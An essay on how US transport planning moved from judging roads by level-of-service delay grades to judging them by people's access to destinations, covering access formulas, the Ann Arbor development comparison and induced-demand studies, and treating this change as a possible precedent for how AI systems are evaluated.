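# From vehicle flow to access: transport planning's change of metric as a precedent for evaluating AI systems

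## Vehicle flow, access and the question for AI evaluation

Transport agencies decide which roads to widen and which buildings to allow partly by measuring traffic. In the United States the usual measure is level of service (LOS), a grade from A to F for how freely vehicles move along a road or through a junction. Since the 1970s some planning researchers have argued for judging transport by access instead, meaning how many useful places people can reach with a given amount of time and money. Planners often call this "accessibility", but they are not referring to provision for disabled people. People who build and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar choice. They can score a system on tasks that are easy to mark, or try to find out what its users get done with it. The transport reform is a possible precedent for AI evaluation because it is decades old and has left a record.

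Two housing projects in Ann Arbor, Michigan, are similar in forecast vehicle trips per home but differ widely in access to jobs. Jonathan Levine, in *The Accessibility Shift* (2020), compared a downtown tower of 216 homes with a development of 473 condominiums about six kilometres from the centre. The traffic forecasts were 112 trips for the tower in the busiest afternoon hour and 265 for the condominiums in the busiest morning hour, or 0.52 and 0.56 trips per home. Levine also calculated how much each new resident would add to the county's total access to jobs by car, counting the average resident as 1. A tower resident would add 1.86 and a condominium resident 0.59.

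Levine also moved the condominiums, on paper, to a remote site 41 kilometres from the centre. Their access score fell by 91%, to roughly 0.05. Levine does not give seconds of delay for each site, so this traffic comparison is only an illustration. On country roads with few cars, a few hundred extra trips would probably delay hardly anyone. The tower would send its trips into busy downtown junctions, where each extra car delays many others. A planner who looked only at vehicle delay could well prefer the remote site, which is by far the worst of the three for access.

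### Where the letter grades came from

The grades come from the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the Transportation Research Board (TRB)'s American handbook for working out how much traffic a road can carry. According to TRB's *Highway Capacity Manual, 3rd Edition*, the first edition appeared in 1950, and the second introduced LOS in 1965.

Keese, Pinnell and Drew (1965), in *Highway Capacity*, explained the change to fellow engineers shortly before the manual's second edition. The 1950 manual mostly used two figures. "Possible" capacity was the largest number of vehicles that could pass in an hour under prevailing conditions. "Practical" capacity was the largest number that could pass before crowding caused "unreasonable delay, hazard, or restriction to the driver's freedom to maneuver". Each agency had to judge for itself what was unreasonable.

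The committee that revised the manual kept possible capacity but replaced practical capacity with six levels of service, from free flow at A, through unstable flow near capacity at E, to forced flow at F. Keese and colleagues wrote that a grade would ideally take in speed, travel time, interruptions, freedom to manoeuvre, safety, comfort, convenience and economy. The committee settled for speed and the ratio of traffic volume to capacity because it had too little data to value or weight the other factors. It also published the boundaries between grades without explaining how it had reached them, which Keese and colleagues thought acceptable in a handbook. The grade was therefore a proxy from the start, limited to what engineers could measure. Even the longer list covered only the driver's trip along the road and left out the places the road led to.

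The measure at traffic signals has since changed. An older method, which appears in the City of Los Angeles' *Signalized Intersection Capacity Data*, used the share of green phases that traffic filled completely during the peak hour, with a maximum of 0.1 for a B and 0.3 for a C. By 1994 the measure was time spent stopped, and an F began at 60 seconds, according to the table *LOS Designation in the Highway Capacity Manual (1994)*. Engineers now use control delay, which the Town of Babylon's *Level of Service Definitions* breaks down into the time a driver loses while braking, moving up the queue, waiting and accelerating again. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) gives the current limits in *Results and Measure of Effectiveness (MOEs)*, and the descriptions below follow Babylon's.

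| Grade | Average control delay per vehicle | Conditions at the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 seconds or less | Most vehicles arrive on green and do not stop |
| B | over 10, up to 20 seconds | More vehicles stop |
| C | over 20, up to 35 seconds | Some drivers may wait through a whole signal cycle |
| D | over 35, up to 55 seconds | Congestion becomes noticeable |
| E | over 55, up to 80 seconds | Drivers frequently wait through a whole cycle |
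| F | over 80 seconds | Most drivers find the delay unacceptable |

A junction's overall grade depends only on the average delay per vehicle, so a full bus counts no more than a car with one person in it.

### The traffic-impact study

When a developer proposes a large building, the agency often asks for a traffic-impact study to find out whether the roads can take the extra traffic and, if not, what the developer should do about it. TxDOT's *Analysis Methodology* sets out a typical procedure. Before anyone counts traffic, the parties agree on the study years and on which results will be acceptable.

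1. **Count.** Engineers count vehicles at nearby junctions in the morning and evening peaks. Where they study several junctions, they typically take the hour with the highest combined total. They then grade the junctions as they stand.
2. **Forecast.** They look up trip rates for the type of building, usually in a manual from the Institute of Transportation Engineers, and apply them to its floor area or number of homes. They may subtract trips that stay within the site and trips by drivers who would have passed anyway. Engineering judgement assigns the rest to particular streets.
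3. **Compute delay.** They scale present traffic up to a future year, add traffic from other approved projects, and calculate delay with and without the new building.
4. **Grade.** They convert the delays into letters and compare these with the agreed threshold.
5. **Mitigate.** If a junction falls short, they first try retiming its signals. If that fails they consider changing its layout, and where a road would run over capacity they can propose widening it. The developer is responsible for carrying out the remedy.

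A project can also pass by including fewer homes, which lowers the trip forecast and can improve the LOS grade. Levine describes the local planner's options as accepting a project, rejecting it, or modifying it and adding requirements. Ohio's transport department says engineers rely on LOS to determine the "size and scope" of development projects.

Suppose a junction would have an average delay of 50 seconds without a new block of flats and 58 seconds with it. The grade would drop from D to E, and if the agency insists on D, the developer must retime the signals, pay for road works or shrink the block. At a quieter junction, the same eight seconds might raise the delay from 21 to 29. The grade would stay at C, and the developer wouldn't have to do any of this. Delay rules therefore make it harder to build in places that are already busy, which are often close to where people need to go.

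TxDOT's procedure covers crash records, pavements and crossings as well as delay, but it has no step for estimating how many jobs or shops the new residents could reach.

### How a grade became a rule

LOS was always meant to guide decisions as well as describe traffic. Keese and colleagues presented it in 1965 as a way for engineers and administrators to provide the best service they could afford. That left the choice of grade open, but state agencies have since written particular grades into their manuals. The National Academies' *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025), a review of state practice, found that most state transport departments use a grade as a design target, typically D in urban areas and C in rural ones.

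Some of the rules are quite mechanical. According to the National Academies, Maryland requires mitigation if a development pushes an otherwise acceptable junction below D. Illinois may build an interchange if ordinary improvements would still leave a junction at E or F in the design year. Missouri accepts an E at peak times in urban areas. The same queue of cars can therefore lead to road works in one state and no action in another, which suggests that the letter alone does not determine how much delay is too much.

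In the 2025 review's survey, 41 of 51 departments replied, and all 41 use LOS in some form. By the National Academies' approximate counts, 40 consider it in traffic engineering studies, 39 in road or junction design and 19 in assessing land-use projects. For traffic-impact studies, 28 departments analyse the peak hour, so the busiest hour can determine how much road there is for the whole day. Oregon's department complained that LOS is easy to manipulate, because small changes to the inputs can be enough to meet a target. Such changes might be made in the forecasting step described above.

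No federal regulation explicitly requires a particular LOS grade. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evolving Use of Level of Service Metrics in Transportation Analysis*, some state and local officials thought one did, and the Federal Highway Administration issued a memo in 2016 to correct them. Their mistake was understandable, because federal regulations refer agencies to an industry design guide that recommends LOS targets. Some states do require LOS standards by law. Washington's Growth Management Act requires local governments to set them, and the Thurston Regional Planning Council's *Level of Service Standard and Measurements* (2025) notes that they must now cover several modes of travel. Elsewhere, much of the rule's force seems to come from manuals and professional habit.

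### What LOS does well

Levine wants access to replace LOS in these decisions but concedes that LOS has advantages. Engineers can observe delay directly, it has only one dimension, and anyone can understand a delay measured in seconds. A common manual and common software let reviewers check a consultant's work, and the U.S. Department of Transportation points out that a letter grade conveys a technical result to people who would never read the analysis. Access is harder to measure because it requires data on both the transport system and the places it serves, and the result is harder to interpret, although Levine thinks better mapping tools and data are removing much of this obstacle.

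Delay is close to the right measure for running a junction. A signal engineer cannot move homes nearer to shops, but can give one approach five more seconds of green light and use delay to check whether that helped. Delay is less suitable when an agency uses the junction's delay-based grade to decide where homes may go, because distance then matters a great deal and average delay at a junction does not capture it.

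### Travel as a derived demand

The case for access rests on an old idea in economics, that travel is mostly a derived demand, meaning that people want it for the sake of something else. Most people who drive to a supermarket want groceries and would skip the drive if they could. Levine concludes that access is the service a transport system provides and that movement is one means of providing it. Proximity is another, since a shop that opens round the corner improves access even if nobody travels faster. Mobility, in this usage, is how far or how fast people or vehicles can move, regardless of their destination.

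One objection is that people do not behave as if travel were merely a burden, since they choose distant homes and pass the nearest shop for a better one. Levine replies that they are weighing travel time against other things they value, which is compatible with derived demand. A stronger counterexample would be people who take the long way home to spend more time in the car, but Levine thinks they are rare. That seems right for commuting and errands, though less obviously so for Sunday drives, and the claim covers only the large majority of trips.

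A new road improves access if the gain in speed outweighs any spreading out of destinations, and dense building can harm access if it slows everyone down too much, so improving access does not always mean having fewer cars. Other traffic measures are easy to confuse with access. Vehicle throughput is the number of vehicles that pass a point in a given time, and like LOS it rewards vehicle movement. Vehicle miles traveled (VMT) is the total distance driven, often per resident or per worker. California replaced delay with VMT in environmental review, but VMT can be low either because destinations are nearby or because people cannot reach them. Induced travel is the extra driving caused by making a road wider or faster.

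### Evaluation targets and training objectives

A proxy is something measured in place of the thing people care about. T4America's *Things DOTs say*, an advocacy group's critique of LOS, calls traffic flow a proxy and argues that agencies measure it in place of people's ability to reach their destinations. In AI, "proxy" can mean two quite different things, which an example helps to distinguish.

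Suppose a company builds an assistant to help people fill in tax returns. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to raise a score, such as the probability the model gives to the correct next word in a text, or the rating a second program gives to its answers. That score is the training objective. The company then tests several trained versions on 500 tax questions with known answers and releases the version that gets the most right. The share of right answers is the evaluation target, the quantity the company uses to judge the system and that its staff therefore work to raise. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like these 500 questions, is a benchmark. The customer wanted a correct return without much trouble, which neither the training objective nor the evaluation target measures.

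If the company instead judged versions by how many customers filed a correct return, it would have changed its evaluation target. The training software would keep raising the same score until somebody changed the training objective too. But in practice, a company may feed a benchmark's automatic marks back into training, which makes the evaluation target a training objective as well. Any flaw in the scoring then probably matters more, because the software can try far more small changes than a team of people could.

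LOS is an evaluation target, because engineers and property developers see the grade and change their plans in response. The closest transport equivalent to a training objective is perhaps the delay figure that signal-timing software is designed to reduce. The transport record is therefore most directly relevant to how people choose and judge AI systems, and only indirectly to what training optimizes.

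Construct validity and Goodhart's law also apply to both fields. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once people or systems work to raise the measure.

### Four tests for a precedent

Levine treats a change of measure as only a starting point. New measures can help people see a problem differently, which can make new policies easier to adopt, and those policies can in time change what gets built. Each step can fail separately, so a usable precedent has to pass more than one test.

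- **Did agencies replace the metric?** An agency that publishes maps of access while LOS still decides its permits has added a measure and replaced nothing. It also matters what came in: a second measure of vehicle traffic would make a poor precedent for a move to access.
- **Did decisions change?** The evidence would be roads, buildings or grants that won approval under the new measure and would have lost under the old one, or the reverse. New wording in a plan is much weaker evidence.
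- **Did outcomes improve?** People should be able to reach more of what they need for the same time and money. A rise in the agency's own score is not enough, and a fair test needs some idea of what would have happened without the change.
- **Does the mechanism carry over to AI?** Derived demand is a claim about trips, and the argument needs a counterpart for what people want from an AI system. It also needs somebody in the planning agency's position, with the power to make others act on the result, and a way to measure what users achieve that is cheap enough for routine use.

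## How access is calculated and when it disagrees with traffic measures

Resources' *Getting There from Mobility to Accessibility in Transportation Planning* describes a business traveller who could manage five meetings in Europe but only three in the United States. The people he wanted to see were further apart in the United States, though traffic was no slower and meetings were no longer. A measure of access would show this difference, but average speed would not. To use access, a planning office needs a way to express "how much people can reach" as a number.

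Miller, in *Measuring Accessibility* (2020), shows that most of the usual measures follow one pattern. The analyst picks a starting point and a kind of destination, gives each destination a weight that shrinks as the trip gets harder, and adds up the results:

Access = O₁ · f(t₁) + O₂ · f(t₂) + O₃ · f(t₃) + …

Here O₁ is the size of the first destination, such as the number of jobs in a district, and t₁ is the travel time to it. The discount function f turns a travel time into a weight. The sum covers every district the analyst chooses to include.

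A cruder measure counts only the distance to the nearest station or shop, leaving out any others nearby. Miller thinks it is unsuitable on its own because it would rate a home 1.0 km from one station above a home 1.1 km from two.

### Counting, discounting and the logsum

The cumulative-opportunities measure counts the destinations reachable within a time limit. In the formula, f(t) is 1 up to the limit and 0 beyond it. Miller thinks this is probably the measure practitioners use most, because it is simple to calculate and anyone can understand a result like "12,000 jobs within 30 minutes".

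The analyst has to choose the limit, and neither theory nor data determines it. Limits of 30, 40 and 45 minutes are common. With a 30-minute limit, a job 29.9 minutes away counts in full but one 30.1 minutes away doesn't count. A job five minutes away counts the same as one half an hour away, which is hard to reconcile with how people behave. Miller also reports, from work with two colleagues, that changing the limit can change which neighbourhoods score higher.

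Hansen, in *Accessibility and Residential Growth* (1959), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoided the sharp cut-off. Hansen defined access as "the potential of opportunities for interaction" and let the weight of each destination fall gradually:

Access = O₁ / t₁ˣ + O₂ / t₂ˣ + O₃ / t₃ˣ + …

Planners call this a gravity measure because the pull of a place grows with its size and weakens with its distance, as in Newton's law. The exponent x sets how quickly the pull weakens, and the analyst estimates it from the trips people make. Hansen used travel data from Baltimore to estimate exponents of 2.20 for work, 2.35 for social visits and 3.00 for shopping. With these values, doubling the travel time cuts the weight of a job to about 22% of its former value and that of a shop to 12.5%. This fits Hansen's observation that people will travel further for a job than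 for aspirin.

The exponents depend on how the analyst measures travel time. Hansen added 5 to 8 minutes of "terminal time" to off-peak driving time to account for the two ends of the trip. Earlier studies of city travel had left terminal time out and put the exponent for work at 0.9, so a job twice as far away would count 54% as much. Hansen then calculated scores for 70 areas of Washington, D.C., to test whether they could forecast where new homes would be built. Access and vacant land together did not forecast this reliably enough for practical use. Hansen used the formula for prediction, and planners only later proposed using it to judge plans.

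Geurs and van Wee (2023) point out in *Accessibility* that the word "accessibility" has taken on various meanings since Hansen. American federal law lists "accessibility and mobility" as goals. Levine objects that this counts mobility twice, because ease of movement is already part of access.

Many analysts now replace Hansen's power of travel time with an exponential discount, f(t) = exp(−βt). Levine used β = 0.13 for car trips to work in Ann Arbor, which means each extra minute reduces a job's weight by about 12%, however long the trip already is, and the weight halves every 5.3 minutes. With Hansen's exponent for work, an extra minute reduces the weight by about 10% at 20 minutes but by less than 4% at an hour, so the analyst has to choose the shape of the curve as well as its steepness.

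Verma, Debnath and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a generalized accessibility measure for transportation equity and efficiency*, compared counting with discounting for car trips in the Chicago area. With a 60-minute limit, the plain count was as much as 800% above the discounted score. The size of the gap means little, because a count can never be lower than a discounted score and a steeper discount would widen the gap. It is more informative that the gap was largest in remote areas and smallest in the urban core. Counting therefore makes remote areas look relatively better served, and Verma and colleagues worry that planners would then see less need to invest there. Their own measure discounts destinations up to a limit and drops everything beyond it, so a planner can still ask what people can reach in 30 minutes.

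Economists get to access from a model of choice. Suppose that each destination offers a benefit, V, which rises with what the place provides and falls with the trouble of getting there. Each person also has private reasons for liking some places more than others, which the analyst cannot see, and picks whichever place is best overall. In the standard version of this model, the multinomial logit, the benefit people can expect from their best option is:

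Access = ln[exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + exp(V₃) + …]

The measure is called the logsum because it uses the natural logarithm (ln) of a sum. It equals the consumer surplus from the choice, a standard economic measure of how much better off people are, so an agency could use it directly in a cost-benefit analysis. Miller says agencies rarely do, perhaps because the calculations are complex. The analyst has to decide what goes into V and then estimate V from data on where people travel.

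Miller uses a 1983 proof by Alex Anas to show that the geographers' gravity score and the economists' logsum are closer than the two groups tend to realise. If V₁ = ln(O₁) − βt₁, then exp(V₁) = O₁ · exp(−βt₁), and the logsum is the logarithm of the gravity score, so the two measures rank places in the same order.

An invented example with two homes shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The home on Elm Street has 500 jobs 10 minutes away, 2,000 jobs 25 minutes away and 10,000 jobs 35 minutes away. The home on Mill Lane has 3,000 jobs 25 minutes away and 4,000 jobs 35 minutes away.

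| Measure | Elm Street | Mill Lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs within 30 minutes | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Jobs within 45 minutes | 12,500 | 7,000 |
| Gravity score, with exp(−0.13t) | 319 | 159 |
| Logsum | 5.77 | 5.07 |

Mill Lane scores higher than Elm Street with a 30-minute limit but lower on every other measure. Elm Street's gravity score is about twice Mill Lane's, while its logsum is only 14% higher. That 14% has no meaning because a logsum has no natural zero. If the analyst adds 10 to every V, every logsum rises by 10 but nobody's choice changes. For this reason, Miller warns against comparing raw scores between cities or between groups of people with separate models.

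Differences between scores within one model are meaningful. Elm Street's score is 0.70 higher than Mill Lane's, and each minute of travel subtracts 0.13, so the two homes would score the same if every job were about 5.4 minutes closer to Mill Lane.

### What else the analyst has to decide

The formulas leave the analyst to choose a mode of travel and a time of day, which matters because access by car differs from access by bus and both change over the day. The analyst must also decide how far away a job can be and still count. Miller says that jobs in Montreal, over 500 km away, are presumably irrelevant to a Toronto resident, but that jobs in Hamilton, 70 km away, are a harder case. Almost all measures of job access used in practice also treat every job as equally valuable to every worker, so an unemployed nurse's score rises when a warehouse opens nearby.

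Competition is another complication, since only one person can fill each job. Somebody who lives next to a large business district may have thousands of rivals next door. Miller gives a version that corrects for this:

Aᵢ = O₁ · f(tᵢ₁) / B₁ + O₂ · f(tᵢ₂) / B₂ + …

Bⱼ = W₁ · f(t₁ⱼ) / A₁ + W₂ · f(t₂ⱼ) / A₂ + …

Aᵢ is access from home district i, tᵢⱼ is the travel time from there to job district j, and Wᵢ is the number of workers who live in district i. Bⱼ measures competition for jobs in district j. It is larger when more workers are within easy reach of those jobs, and the jobs then add less to anyone's access. Workers with many other options compete less, so their own access is in the denominator.

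Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to calculating access. In *National-Scale Multimodal Accessibility Fields from Open Geospatial Data*, Zacher, Stille-Hönig and Lienkamp (2026) used ordinary hardware to calculate access to 108 kinds of destination, by nine modes or combinations of modes, for almost 40 million small cells covering Germany. The calculation still involves judgement; for example, their public transport scores use the timetable for Monday mornings between 7 and 9, when service is good. They also cite a 2022 comparison in which standard software packages produced different travel times and access maps from identical inputs.

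An agency can influence an access score considerably through the settings it chooses. Oregon's transport department complained that small changes to the inputs can improve a LOS grade, and an access score has more settings to adjust. An AI developer that replaced a test score with a measure of what users can get done would probably have the same problem, because it would have to decide which tasks to include, how to weight them and how much of the user's time to count against the score. Publishing the settings in advance would help in both fields.

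### When a faster road reduces access

Suppose 1,000 jobs lie 10 km from a suburb and traffic moves at 30 km/h. An agency then widens the road, raising the speed to 40 km/h. When each job is discounted by exp(−0.13t), where t is travel time, the effect on access depends on whether the jobs stay where they are.

| | Distance | Speed | Travel time | Access score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the widening | 10 km | 30 km/h | 20 minutes | 74 |
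| After, if the jobs stay put | 10 km | 40 km/h | 15 minutes | 142 |
| After, if the jobs spread out | 14 km | 40 km/h | 21 minutes | 65 |

In the last row, traffic is a third faster and the road would probably earn a better LOS grade, yet the access score has dropped by 12%. The score would have fallen at any distance beyond 13.3 km, because that is how far a driver gets in 20 minutes at the new speed. A count of jobs within 30 minutes would be 1,000 in every row. With a 20-minute limit, the count would drop from 1,000 to zero when the jobs spread out.

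Levine's point is about the middle row. If the analyst assumes that homes and jobs stay where they are, a road can change only the travel time in the formula. A shorter time can never lower the score, so every mobility gain counts as an access gain. Levine cites several published studies and planning analyses that make this assumption, mostly implicitly. An agency could adopt an access score based on this assumption and still favour every road that speeds up traffic.

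Even with fixed land use, the two measures might still lead the agency to choose different roads, because saving five minutes on the way to 10,000 jobs adds more access than saving five minutes on the way to 100. But the agency could not discover that a faster road had done harm. The University of Minnesota's *Accessibility Through Accountability* likewise lists land-use change among the things that speed-based evaluation misses.

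Real roads may rarely produce the result in the last row. Martens, in *A People-Centred Approach to Accessibility* (2020), doubts that any single project changes a city's layout much, since new buildings are a small addition to the existing ones. The invented example supports this doubt. If traffic kept flowing at 40 km/h, about 88% of the 1,000 jobs would have to move out to 14 km before access fell below its old level.

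The answer changes a lot if congestion returns. Susan Handy, a transport researcher, described in Access Magazine in 1994 how this might happen, after moving from Berkeley to Austin. Driving was a pain in Berkeley, but she could walk to a supermarket, a bookshop and her favourite restaurants. She found driving easy in Austin, but the places she liked were missing. Handy argued that new freeways let development spread out, which leaves people with little choice but to drive, and the roads fill up again. If that extra traffic brings the speed in the example back down to 32 km/h, access falls once about 24% of the jobs have moved. The case for judging road projects by access rather than speed therefore depends heavily on how much driving and building a new road induces.

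Merlin, Levine and Grengs (2018), in *Accessibility analysis for transportation projects and plans*, compared access and mobility results for two packages of transport projects in San Antonio, Texas, looking ten years ahead and accounting for land-use change. The results differed strongly, so the two measures can disagree about actual proposals, although such a finding depends on the quality of the land-use forecast.

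### Ann Arbor and "compared to what?"

Access and traffic measures part company more readily over buildings than over roads, because a new building changes where people live or work by definition. Levine's comparison of a downtown tower with condominiums about six kilometres out used a quantity called access elasticity:

Access elasticity = percentage change in total access ÷ percentage change in population

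Total access here means access to jobs by car, calculated with the gravity formula, for all of Washtenaw County, which surrounds Ann Arbor and had 344,791 residents. One building barely changes the total for a county that size, and dividing that change by the equally small change in population makes the result readable.

| | Downtown tower | Condominiums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New residents | 337 | 738 |
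| Change in county population | +0.098% | +0.214% |
| Change in total access | +0.182% | +0.125% |
| Access elasticity (from unrounded figures) | 1.86 | 0.59 |

The tower would add more access to the county than the condominiums would, with fewer than half as many new residents. Both projects would raise the total, but the condominiums would lower the average because their residents could reach less than the county's typical current resident. Levine also tested the condominiums at an imaginary site 16 km from the centre, where the elasticity fell by 26%, to about 0.44.

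Levine's method still uses the traffic-impact study. It adds the seconds of delay that the study predicts at nearby junctions to the travel times of everyone who would pass through them. The tower's 1.86 therefore already accounts for the time that existing residents would lose in the extra traffic, which is all that a delay standard would measure. TRB's *Accessibility Measures in Practice*, a research project that led to a guide for transport agencies, similarly argues that measuring access could draw attention to projects that agencies would otherwise pass over because of their effect on congestion.

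Scoring a single building raises what Levine calls the "compared-to-what?" question. A downtown tower slows its neighbours' travel and, if it contains only homes, gives them no new destinations. The people who move in presumably gain, but nobody knows where they lived before or where they would live if the city refused permission. Elasticity avoids this problem by using the average existing resident, who counts as 1, as the baseline. The baseline varies by region, so a small town does not fail for having fewer jobs than a large one.

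This practical fix leaves the original question unanswered. If the buyers of the condominiums would otherwise have lived at the remote site 41 km out, where the elasticity was about 0.05, building the condominiums is a large improvement. If they would have found flats downtown, it is a loss. The condominiums score 0.59 in both cases. Levine therefore declines to treat 1 as a pass mark, notes that new projects seem to reach it only close to the centre, and leaves the threshold to local judgement. The score is useful for comparing sites within a county, but it does not settle whether a planning board should reject a project.

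### What access is for

Reformers who agree on how to calculate access can still disagree about why it should be improved. Levine holds that access is a benefit in itself, which follows from treating travel as a derived demand, meaning that people travel mainly to reach destinations. On this view, a project that improves access provides a benefit even if people drive just as much afterwards.

Levine contrasts this with a view he considers common, that access is worth pursuing to the extent that it cuts driving, reduces inequality or helps the economy. He objects that the view implies access is worth nothing without these benefits, which makes no sense if access is the purpose of travel. He also considers the view risky for reformers, because studies disagree about how much less people drive in compact neighbourhoods, and opponents can use the disagreement as a reason to keep measuring delay.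 Levine would rather state goals such as cleaner air separately and weigh them openly against access.

Levine cites Handy for the view he rejects, but her texts only partly fit it. In 1994 she wrote that higher levels of access "are inherently a good thing", which is close to Levine's position. He cites her 2002 report, *Accessibility- vs. Mobility-Enhancing Strategies for Addressing Automobile Dependence in the U.S.*, where she again calls access the end and mobility the means. In it she judges policies largely by whether they reduce driving, as its title suggests, and warns that there is "no guarantee" that better access will do so. Levine describes her 2002 test fairly enough, but she did not hold that access is worthless unless it reduces driving.

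Handy also reports evidence against Levine's claim that few people take the long way home for the sake of the drive. In a survey of San Francisco Bay Area residents by Patricia Mokhtarian and Ilan Salomon, three-quarters of respondents said they sometimes or often travel "just for the fun of it", and nearly two-thirds said they at least sometimes take a longer route to see more of their surroundings. Levine's claim looks wrong if it means that few people ever do this. His broader claim that most trips are for the sake of the destination can still be true, because the survey figures are shares of people, not of trips.

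Martens accepts that access is a better goal than mobility but thinks that swapping one indicator for the other would change little, because roads would often still score higher. In rich countries most adults can use a car, so a faster road improves access for many people, while a faster bus does nothing for a car owner whose car is still quicker. The same increase in speed also adds more access for cars, because the area within reach grows with the square of speed. With half an hour to spend and free movement in every direction, going from 40 to 45 km/h adds 334 square kilometres, compared with 137 for going from 15 to 20 km/h. And if economists value access by what people will pay for it, drivers count for more because they tend to have higher incomes than bus passengers.

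Planners can correct for income, or give extra weight to gains for people who start with little access. Martens guesses, without a calculation, that these adjustments would not be enough to change the result. He also warns reformers against adjusting the measure until it favours the projects they like. His argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use access scores to get fewer roads, but less of one for Levine, who can count a road that improves access as a success.

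Martens bases his own proposal on a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people design a society without knowing who they will be in it. Somebody who might turn out to be poor, frail or unable to drive would want a guarantee of being able to get around, but would not spend unlimited money on it. Martens concludes that governments owe everyone a sufficient level of access. Under his proposal, planners would identify the groups below that level and consider only projects that help them. Raising average access would not count as success, because the average can rise while the worst-off gain nothing.

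Miller thinks it very hard, perhaps impossible, to define a meaningful threshold for good or poor access, because the scores have no natural zero and every region will always have a bottom 10%. This objection applies most strongly to the logsum. A rule that everyone should be able to reach a doctor within 30 minutes is easy to state and check, and a crude count of destinations within a time limit may be the best measure for setting a threshold. Zacher and colleagues tested the travel-time targets for basic services in Bavaria's state planning system and found strong differences between modes of transport.

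Some researchers want to go further and measure access for each person, including everything that affects whether that person can use a service. Being near a clinic does little for someone who has no insurance or does not know that they need a doctor. Levine agrees that these barriers matter but does not want them all in the planner's metric. He compares access measures to eyeglass prescriptions, which have to suit the wearer and the task. A public health department would need a different measure from a transport planner, who can move a bus route or change the zoning around a clinic but cannot provide insurance. A score that included insurance would therefore be a poor guide to the planner's work.

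A highway department could use the same reasoning to defend the measures that Levine wants to replace. If it has no power over zoning, it might argue that it can change only speed, so LOS fits its work perfectly. The best answer is probably that the department influences more than it legally controls. If its roads affect where homes and jobs go, then it is partly responsible for the distances between them, and a metric that leaves out distance does not fit its work.

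## Statistical studies of road building and of access

Agencies widen roads to reduce delay, but this fails if the wider roads induce enough extra driving to fill the new lanes. Researchers have counted traffic on new roads since at least the 1940s, but a count on one road cannot separate new trips from trips that drivers have moved from another street. To tell the two apart, researchers need figures for whole cities.

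### Do new lanes fill up?

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured interstate road space and driving in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They calculated each area's road space (in lane-kilometres) and driving (in vehicle-kilometres) from the length, lanes and daily traffic that states report to the federal government for their interstate highways. Over the 20 years, the average area's interstate road space grew by 12%, while the number of vehicles using an average lane each day rose from 4,832 to 9,361.

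They then estimated an elasticity, the percentage by which driving rises when road space rises by 1%. In the equation it is ρ:

ln(driving) = constant + ρ · ln(road space) + effects of population, climate and so on

A hypothetical city illustrates why the size of ρ matters. It has 1,000 lane-kilometres of highway carrying 10 million vehicle-kilometres a day, or 10,000 vehicles per lane, and adds 100 more lane-kilometres.

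| Elasticity (ρ) | Driving afterwards (million vehicle-km a day) | Vehicles per lane | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no induced travel) | 10.00 | 9,091 | −9.1% |
| 0.5 | 10.49 | 9,535 | −4.7% |
| 0.86 | 10.85 | 9,867 | −1.3% |
| 1.03 | 11.03 | 10,029 | +0.3% |

Earlier studies of whole areas generally put ρ between 0.3 and 0.7, which implies that about half of the congestion relief from new roads would last. Duranton and Turner's preferred estimate of 1.03 implies that none of it would.

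It is hard to show that the roads cause the driving. Governments may build where traffic is already growing, which would make the estimate of ρ too high, or build roads to support declining cities, which would make it too low. Comparing areas with each other, while controlling for population, terrain and climate, gave an estimate of 0.86. Comparing each area with itself ten years earlier, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the place, gave 1.00. The 1.03 estimate comes from instrumental variables.

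An instrument is something that predicts how much road a city has but has no other connection with how much people drive there today. Duranton and Turner took three from old maps: the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the main railway lines of 1898, and a 1947 plan for the interstate network. Explorers looked for easy ways across the country, and many interstates follow the same routes. The railway companies wanted to make money from trains and could hardly have foreseen car traffic a century later. Duranton and Turner used the maps to predict each area's road space and then related driving to that prediction, which keeps lanes built because of recent traffic out of the comparison. The method works only after controlling for population, because the 1947 planners gave more road to large cities, and large cities still have more traffic.

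The methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that ρ is close to 1 for interstates, but weaker evidence that it is exactly 1. The margin of error around 1.03 runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.25, and the explorers' routes alone give an estimate of 0.75. Estimates for single years fall from 1.18 in 1983 to 0.93 in 2003, although the drop may be due to chance. For other main roads in cities, ρ is between 0.67 and 0.89, and the old maps predict those roads too poorly to serve as a check. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion?* concludes more cautiously that new capacity draws more vehicles and "does not fully eliminate congestion", which allows for some relief from a wider road.

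Delay depends on when people drive as well as on daily traffic per lane, and the timing of driving has changed since 2003. The *2025 Urban Mobility Report* (Schrank, Albert and colleagues, 2025) found that midday, midweek and weekend slowdowns now make up a larger share of delay in American cities, and it attributes part of the shift to hybrid work. If new traffic goes into the quieter hours, a peak-hour target is easier to meet at the same ρ. Even so, delay grew by 22% between 2014 and 2024, while driving grew by 13%.

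Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra driving comes from when an area's interstates grow by 10%. They attribute 19 to 29% of it to lorries, 9 to 39% to residents driving more, 5 to 21% to people moving in and at most 10% to drivers switching from other roads. These shares add up to 99% if all are at the top of their ranges but only 33% if all are at the bottom, so this is the least certain part of the paper. The low figure for switching is still important because it suggests that new interstates do little to relieve other roads.

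### Why a delay target fails, and who gains anyway

In Duranton and Turner's model, people add trips until the time and trouble of one more equals what it is worth to them. New lanes make every trip quicker at first, so people make trips that were not worth making before, and the added cars bring the delay back. If ρ is 1, this stops only when each lane is as full as before. This example of Goodhart's law doesn't require the gaming of a score usually associated with it. The agency really did reduce delay, and the faster traffic attracted the cars that undid the improvement.

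Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that areas with more buses had less driving on their interstates, presumably because when one driver switches to the bus, another takes the space on the road. An agency that judged buses by delay would therefore see no benefit, even though the passengers got where they were going. Duranton and Turner conclude that charging for congested roads is the main remaining way to reduce congestion. That supports a change of policy rather than of metric, since an agency could charge for roads and still measure delay.

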